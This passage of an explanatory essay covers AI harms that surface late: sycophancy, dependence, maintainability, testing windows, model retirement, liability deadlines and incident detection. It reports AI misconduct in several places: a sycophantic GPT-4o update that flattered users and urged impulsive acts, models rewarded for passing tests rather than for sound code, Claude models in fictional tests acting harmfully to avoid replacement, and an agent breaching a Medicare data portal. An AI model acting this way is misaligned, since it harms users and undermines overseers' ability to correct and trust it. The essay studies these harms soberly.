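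None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The results were good but testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. Early approval therefore favoured the sycophantic model twice, in training and in the decision to release it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

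In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That fits the explanation that blames early ratings, but the problem became obvious within days, and testers had partly noticed it beforehand. OpenAI might have approved the update just as readily after a longer A/B test that counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main fault was probably what OpenAI measured and how it weighed the evidence, more than how long it waited.

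Some of the harm could still have surfaced much later. If someone resigned or ended a relationship that weekend because the model encouraged it, restoring the old version on Monday wouldn't have reversed the decision, and the person might not have regretted it for months.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user ratings looked good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model earlier. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This measure is closer to hindsight feedback, but people can stay satisfied with advice that harmed them if they never learn of the harm.

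### Effects on users over weeks and months

Dependence and loss of skill can take much longer to notice than flattery. Someone who consults a chatbot about every difficult email may find it helpful each time, and discover a year later that they struggle to write one alone.

Anderson and colleagues cite studies that offer some evidence of such effects. Luettgau and co-authors (2025) found that people readily took personal advice from AI models but that their well-being did not improve. A missing benefit matters less than damage, but it also would not show up in an early rating. A 2026 study led by Myra Cheng supports the concern about dependence more directly. It found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less willing to act for the good of others.

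Press reports have described more serious cases. Anderson and colleagues describe families who watched a relative rely on a chatbot more and more over several weeks, withdraw from other people and lose sleep, sometimes until someone called the emergency services. Single answers seldom seemed catastrophic, but each one continued the conversation and gave the person a little more support for an increasingly detached view of reality. Some users said they were distressed or unsure what was happening to them, and the chatbot continued in the same enthusiastic tone.

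These reports can't show how often such harms happen or how much the chatbot contributed to them. People who are already becoming unwell may talk to it more, so heavy use could be partly a symptom. Research on executives' shares has the same identification problem.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that link AI use to loss of skill, over-reliance and weaker critical thinking, as well as studies that found the opposite when a system asked people to reason for themselves. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay the night before it is due. A chatbot that writes the whole essay will probably get the better rating that evening, but one that asks questions about the argument may leave the student better prepared for a later exam.

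Collecting feedback later would not be enough if developers measured the wrong thing. Suppose a company rewarded its chatbot for each user who still came back every day after three months. People who had lost the confidence to work without it would count as successes. Because dependence takes time to grow, a late measure of usage could reward it more strongly than an early rating.

### Code that passes its tests

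Developers often train AI models to write software by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. The tests run the code and check whether it produces the right results, which takes seconds or minutes. They do not normally check how hard the code will be to change a year later.

Suppose an online shop asks a coding model to add a new sales tax. The model can write the rule once, in a place that every part of the shop's software uses, or copy it into the basket, the invoice, the refund page and the accounts. Both versions charge the right tax at first and pass the same tests. When the tax rate changes the next year, a programmer updates three of the copies but misses the one for refunds. Customers then get the wrong amount back, and someone has to track down the error.

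If a model earns the same reward for copying code as for changing shared code, training won't steer it toward the tidier option. Training may even reinforce copying, because a change to shared code is more likely to break something the tests check. Over many tasks, the model could get steadily better at passing tests while producing software that is harder to maintain, even if it has no intention of leaving that work to somebody else.

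A company could account for some of these problems earlier. An experienced programmer can see the four copies on the first day, as an auditor could have seen Oz's options before they ruined his investors. Developers could also give the model a series of connected tasks and reward it for how the whole series turned out. After adding the tax, the model, or another one, would have to change the rate and then add a second country. A year of ordinary changes might fit into an afternoon. This kind of hindsight feedback would be more reliable than a simulated career because the later changes really happen, though it would still leave out changes that nobody thought to include.

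### What short tests can miss

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish an AI system's immediate output from the longer-term effects of people using it. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure only the output. They can show that a medical chatbot answered correctly, but not whether a patient understood the answer, acted on it or stopped seeing a doctor. Schwartz and colleagues argue that such tests can hide failures that appear only in real use or over longer periods.

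Academic studies of people using AI are often short as well. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 systems that researchers built on language models and described between 2022 and 2024. The researchers studied people using the system in everyday life in only two cases, for three days in one and more than six months in the other. Only five of the 39 evaluations had more than 30 participants. These were research projects, so the figures don't show how large companies test their products, but they help explain why so little evidence about slow effects has been published.

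Short studies can also overstate benefits, because people may enjoy a tool just for being new. Their trust in it changes as they learn what it gets wrong. But Ma and colleagues note that long studies cost more and that many people drop out. If those who found the system harmful leave first, the results will make it look better than it was.

A developer can simulate a million separate chats overnight, but those chats will not show what happens when one person talks to the same model every day for a year. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on a range of tasks when the instructions arrived over several messages instead of all at once. That study measured task performance, so it isn't evidence of harm to users, but it does show that a model's first reply is an unreliable guide to the rest of a conversation.

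Small tests also miss rare harms, regardless of how long they take to appear. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. A two-week trial with 5,000 people would have only a 22% chance of including any such case. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update. The same model would seriously harm about 50,000 people in a month if it had that many users.

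Government testing before release can be brief too. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that told US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Public release could come later still. The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence.

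A draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives had argued that this would slow their releases. For a harm that takes a year on average to surface, the formula from the earlier two-harm example gives a 30-day test about an 8% chance of catching it and a 90-day test about 22%, so most such harms would still surface after the longer test ended.

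These percentages matter less for the dangers the order addresses. It directs agencies to assess advanced cyber capabilities, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software. Testers can ask a model to attack a practice system on the first day and see whether it succeeds, so a month of testing may reveal a lot about these capabilities. It would reveal much less about dependence or the cost of maintaining code, and the order doesn't direct agencies to assess either.

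Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people with knowledge of the framework, reported that it also leaves out *open models*, which anyone can download and run. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests are.

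### Finding slow harm early

Many late harms show signs long before anyone suffers from them. Testers had sensed that something was wrong with the April update. Anyone with the shop's product list could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before the customer paid. In such cases, developers who know what to look for and are willing to act on what they find don't have to wait for the harm.

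ImpactBench, the test that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built, applies this idea to harms that develop slowly. It uses findings about people to decide which behaviour an evaluator should look for in a short conversation. If research suggests that students learn less when a chatbot does their work, the test checks whether a model hands over a finished answer or helps the student reach one. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult for six rounds of conversation, and another judges how the tested model behaved.

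The test has 809 such measures, which the researchers applied to ten leading models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations for desired behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations for harm. In a sample reviewed by human experts, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases.

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out particular faults, and some put pressure on the model, so the 53.1% doesn't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. The test also measures behaviour that may lead to harm, without following a real student until June. It can therefore give early warning only of harms researchers already understand fairly well. For those harms, testing is far quicker and cheaper than waiting, and a developer could run the test on every new version.

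Real use is still the better test for harms that nobody predicted. Schwartz and colleagues recommend *field testing*, which means observing people as they use a system in realistic conditions, together with *red teaming*, in which testers try to make it fail. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a limited group, and stop if problems appear. Staged release can reveal slow harms too, because a harm with a long average delay usually has some early cases.

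Suppose a harm eventually affects one user in 1,000 and takes a year on average to surface. A trial with 2,000 people would include about two who would ever suffer it, and probably neither would show signs in the first month. If the first stage of a release had a million users, about 1,000 would eventually suffer the harm, and around 80 of them would show it within 30 days. Having more users partly makes up for the short observation period, but it would not help if the harm always took a full year, since there would be no early cases to find.

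Someone also has to notice the harm to those 80 people. If the harm is a mental health crisis, and 5,000 of the million users would have had one that month anyway, 80 more would hardly stand out, because the total would typically vary by about 70 in either direction by chance. A company that only watched for complaints could easily miss the increase.

A fairer comparison would keep a random group of users on the old version after everyone else moved to the new one. The company could then follow both groups for a year and measure what they could do, how they felt about their decisions and how much they relied on the chatbot, as well as whether they liked it. This would extend the test without delaying the release, but most users would have spent that year with the new model before the results arrived.

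## AI harms that appear after a model is retired or legal duties lapse

An AI model has no pay to claw back when it causes harm, but the company that released it, the managers who approved it and the staff who built it can still be held responsible. If the harm takes years to surface, the company may by then have shut down the model and deleted its records, and many of those managers and staff may have left with their pay.

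### What disappears when a model retires

Retiring a model stops it from giving more bad advice, but also makes past harm harder to investigate. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of questions about a medicine. While it is running, a researcher can ask 1,000 such questions and expect about 20 dangerous answers. After it is retired, the researcher has only the conversations that people happened to save. These can prove that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but not how often this happened. The developer also loses the live traffic, where its own monitoring might have revealed the problem.

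Most recent models have lasted between one and two years. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from similar lists by OpenAI and Google Cloud. For Claude and GPT models, the first date is the one in the version's name, which can be a few days before its release.

| Model | Version or release date | Retirement date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
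| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

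Suppose people use a model at a steady rate over a 14-month life. If its harms take a year on average to surface, and do so at a constant rate as in the earlier examples, about 41% will surface before it retires. If they take three years on average, only 17% will.

These dates apply to the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. Ordinary users can lose a model much sooner. GPT-5.1, a version from November 2025, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 lasted only a few days. The two GPT-4o versions that OpenAI is due to shut down in January 2027 date from 2024, so testing them would not show how the April 2025 update behaved.

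Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI's policy is at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or legal concerns require less. However, its list shows three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These notice periods may be enough for a business to switch to another model, but a researcher who has just begun to suspect a slow harm would have to work quickly.

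### Keeping the old model

A company can keep a retired model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, without letting the public use the model. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such promise, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown. Google describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", which does not make clear whether it keeps the weights.

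A company or an independent expert with the weights could test the old model again. To reproduce a specific harmful conversation, they would also need the model's standing instructions, any documents or tools it was using, and a record of what the user asked. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover users' conversations, and a company may have good privacy reasons to delete those.

Anthropic also promised a report on each retired model that includes an interview with the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An interview can't replace testing, because a model may not know what happened to the people it advised.

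Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of running them grow roughly in line with their number. It acknowledges that this is a loss for researchers and hopes to make old models public again at some point. It also reported that, in tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful steps to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. The tests did not examine whether a model would choose an action because its harm would appear after the model was retired.

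### Records that developers must keep

*Article 18* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs, the automatic records of what the system did, is only six months, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The provider must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, but only if it controls them. Nine years after a hiring system's launch, a regulator could therefore read how the company designed it but might be unable to find out why it rejected a particular applicant.

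Neither duty applies yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed both. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a hiring system to private employers on 1 December 2027, make no significant changes to its design, and never have to keep logs under this rule.

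Providers of the general-purpose models behind most chatbots have separate duties. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. All four models in the table that qualify for this deadline will have been retired by then.

The EU's AI Office has five years to impose a fine over a system it supervises directly, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. If an infringement ended when a company retired its system in 2028, the AI Office would normally have to impose the fine by 2033.

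New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must publish safety documents but can black out passages, for example to protect trade secrets. They must keep the blacked-out information for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's SB 53 has the same five-year rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

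An earlier version of the New York law, signed in December 2025, had a rule better suited to harms that emerge slowly. Large developers had to keep a summary of their annual safety audit for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That would be only a little over six years from release for a model retired after 14 months, but 15 years for one that stayed in service for a decade.

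The New York and California laws mainly cover catastrophic risks, so records kept under them would probably do little to help one person harmed by bad advice. Some of the information will survive even if the developer deletes its own copy, because large developers must send New York's financial regulator summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Davis Polk.

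### Claims for injury under EU law

An injured person may still be able to claim compensation long after these records are gone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms that defective products cause, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products that first go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover products that went on the market before then.

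The Council of the EU (2024) explained in the directive's introductory notes that software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Information isn't a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is no different from an error in an e-book. The injured person could reply that the chatbot itself is defective, and courts will probably have to settle the question.

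The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to personal property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who gave up a good job on a chatbot's advice could not claim for the lost salary alone. The online shop whose AI-written code miscalculated refunds could not claim either, because only individuals can claim for their own losses.

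An injured person has to sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They also have to sue before a long-stop period ends, which is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury emerged too slowly for them to sue within ten.

Because the long-stop period starts when the product goes on the market, people who use it later have less time to bring a claim. For an online model, the period presumably starts on the day the developer releases the version in question. If that version was available for 14 months, someone who first used it in the last week would have less than nine years left under the ordinary limit.

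An update restarts the ten years only if it is a *substantial modification*. Product-safety rules may define that term for a particular product. If they don't, the update must both change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Continued learning after release can also substantially modify an AI system.

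Smaller updates don't change the original deadline, even though the manufacturer is liable for defects they introduce. If a small update nine years after release caused a product to damage people's property, those people would have about a year to sue. Replacing a model with a very different one would probably start a new period for the replacement, but wouldn't give people harmed by the old model more time.

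Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that science was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while they controlled the product. This defence is particularly useful against slow harm. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so retiring a model probably ends that control. If research first makes a defect discoverable in 2030, a developer that retired its model in 2028 might still be able to use the defence, but one that kept the model running until 2031 probably could not. Developers may therefore have a reason to retire old models early. EU countries can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

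### An injury discovered in 2038

Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in the EU on 1 March 2027 and retires it on 1 May 2028. In April 2028 the chatbot tells a user that a high dose of a supplement is safe to take for years. The company deletes the conversation six months later. The supplement slowly damages the user's kidneys without causing symptoms, and a doctor discovers the damage on 1 June 2038.

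Assume that the chatbot counts as a medical device, and that its developer is large enough for the RAISE Act to apply. The position in June 2038 would then be:

| Rule | Deadline | Position in June 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs and technical documentation | None, because the chatbot retired before the duties began in August 2028 | The company never had to keep them under these rules |
| New York's RAISE Act, blacked-out information | About March 2032, if published at release | The company may have destroyed it |
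| EU product liability, ordinary long-stop | 1 March 2037 | Too late to claim for damaged property |
| EU product liability, slow-emerging injury | 1 March 2052 | A claim for the kidney damage is still possible |
| EU product liability, three years from knowledge | 1 June 2041, if the user learns everything at once | The user has three years to sue |

The postponement of the AI Act makes little difference here. Even if its duties had applied from the start, the company could have deleted the logs in October 2028 and the technical documentation in March 2037.

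The user can sue but has to show what the chatbot advised and that it was defective. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. That rule may not help the user if the company lawfully deleted the conversation years before anyone complained, because it would have nothing to hand over.

Another rule may help more. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the injury. The court must then presume that point, unless the company can disprove it. The user's own copy of the conversation would make either point much easier to show. If the company still had the weights, an expert could also ask the model the same question many times and measure how often it gave the dangerous answer.

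Suppose instead that the user became ill in 2035 but didn't connect the illness with the chatbot until 2038. The injury would have been apparent within ten years, so the 25-year period probably wouldn't apply, and the user would have no claim under the directive. The extension is for injuries that are slow to emerge, and doesn't obviously help someone who identifies the cause late.

The result would also be different if the company had released the chatbot on 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive would apply, with a ten-year limit and no extension for slow injuries, so the right to claim would have ended in December 2036. National negligence or contract laws might still allow a claim, but they have their own deadlines.

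The company might also no longer exist by 2038. If it doesn't, EU countries can choose whether to compensate the people it harmed from a special fund. If the company survived and lost in court, it would pay out of the money it had then. The managers who approved the chatbot in 2027 would lose nothing unless they still owned shares or the company could recover their pay.

### How long incidents take to come to light

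Some AI incidents cause harm immediately but remain unknown for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

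That delay of about three months includes both the time taken to discover the breach and the time taken to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first, and reporting rules would shorten the second. New York's law will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that one has happened, so a developer that monitors less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

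Few figures exist on how long AI incidents usually take to be discovered. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford University's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They see the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind, but more people were also using AI and more journalists were writing about it. A yearly count doesn't show how long each harm stayed hidden. To measure that, researchers would need to know when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the people affected found out.

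*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tried to find harms sooner by searching 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. An AI model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. The researchers checked a sample of these and found that about three in ten had been picked by mistake. The method could spot new kinds of complaint quickly, but only if users had noticed the harm and connected it with AI. One growing complaint was grief over AI companions that companies had discontinued, so retiring an AI product can itself cause harm.

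Developers and their customers could also look for harm themselves, but many don't. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring them after release, according to a 2026 paper by Dolin and colleagues that Williams and Scurrell cite. Some of the other tools may be monitored without a formal plan, and having a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Still, 9% is low for products that can affect people's health for years. Williams and Scurrell also cite an industry survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they were using.

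### Pay at AI companies

Technology companies commonly give staff shares that vest over about four years. Suppose an engineer receives $1 million of shares at the start of 2027, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. If the engineer leaves after two years, the company normally keeps the unvested $500,000. If the engineer stays and a model they built proves harmful at that point, they keep all the shares unless the company dismisses them or the contract includes malus.

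Staff at some AI companies have been able to sell large amounts of stock. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to Reuters. Two months later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule that made new staff wait six months before any of their shares vested. The change made joining the company less risky, but it also let staff own some of their pay outright sooner.

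In the best-known dispute over reclaiming pay at an AI company, Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company dropped the terms. The dispute was not about harm to users, but such threats could make slow harms take even longer to surface, because former staff may be the first people willing to talk about them.

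There is little public information about whether AI companies can cut or reclaim pay because a model caused harm. American clawback rules apply when a company misreports its finances, so they don't cover a harmful model whose profits were reported accurately.

Even the deferral and clawback periods for British bankers would have been too short for the chatbot case. If the company had awarded its managers' bonuses for 2027 at the start of 2028, a four-year deferral period would have ended in early 2032 and a seven-year clawback period in early 2035. The doctor found the kidney damage more than three years after the clawback period would have ended.

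### Whether anyone has exploited these deadlines

No public evidence shows that an AI company or its staff chose an action because its harm would surface after a model's retirement or a legal deadline. The cost of running old models can explain why companies retire them quickly, and companies have privacy reasons to delete conversations. Competition could still favor less careful companies, even if none intends harm, because a company that releases models with little testing could win customers from a more careful rival long before any slow harm appeared. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

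Researchers could use the new EU dates to look for deliberate timing. A company that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to release products just before 9 December 2026, or high-risk systems just before 2 December 2027, and then to avoid major design changes. If launches clustered before these dates in the EU but not elsewhere, the rules would be a likelier cause than the companies' usual schedules. Even then, a company might only have wanted to avoid paperwork or general legal risk. To show that it expected a particular harm to surface too late, researchers would need evidence of what its managers knew when they chose the release date.
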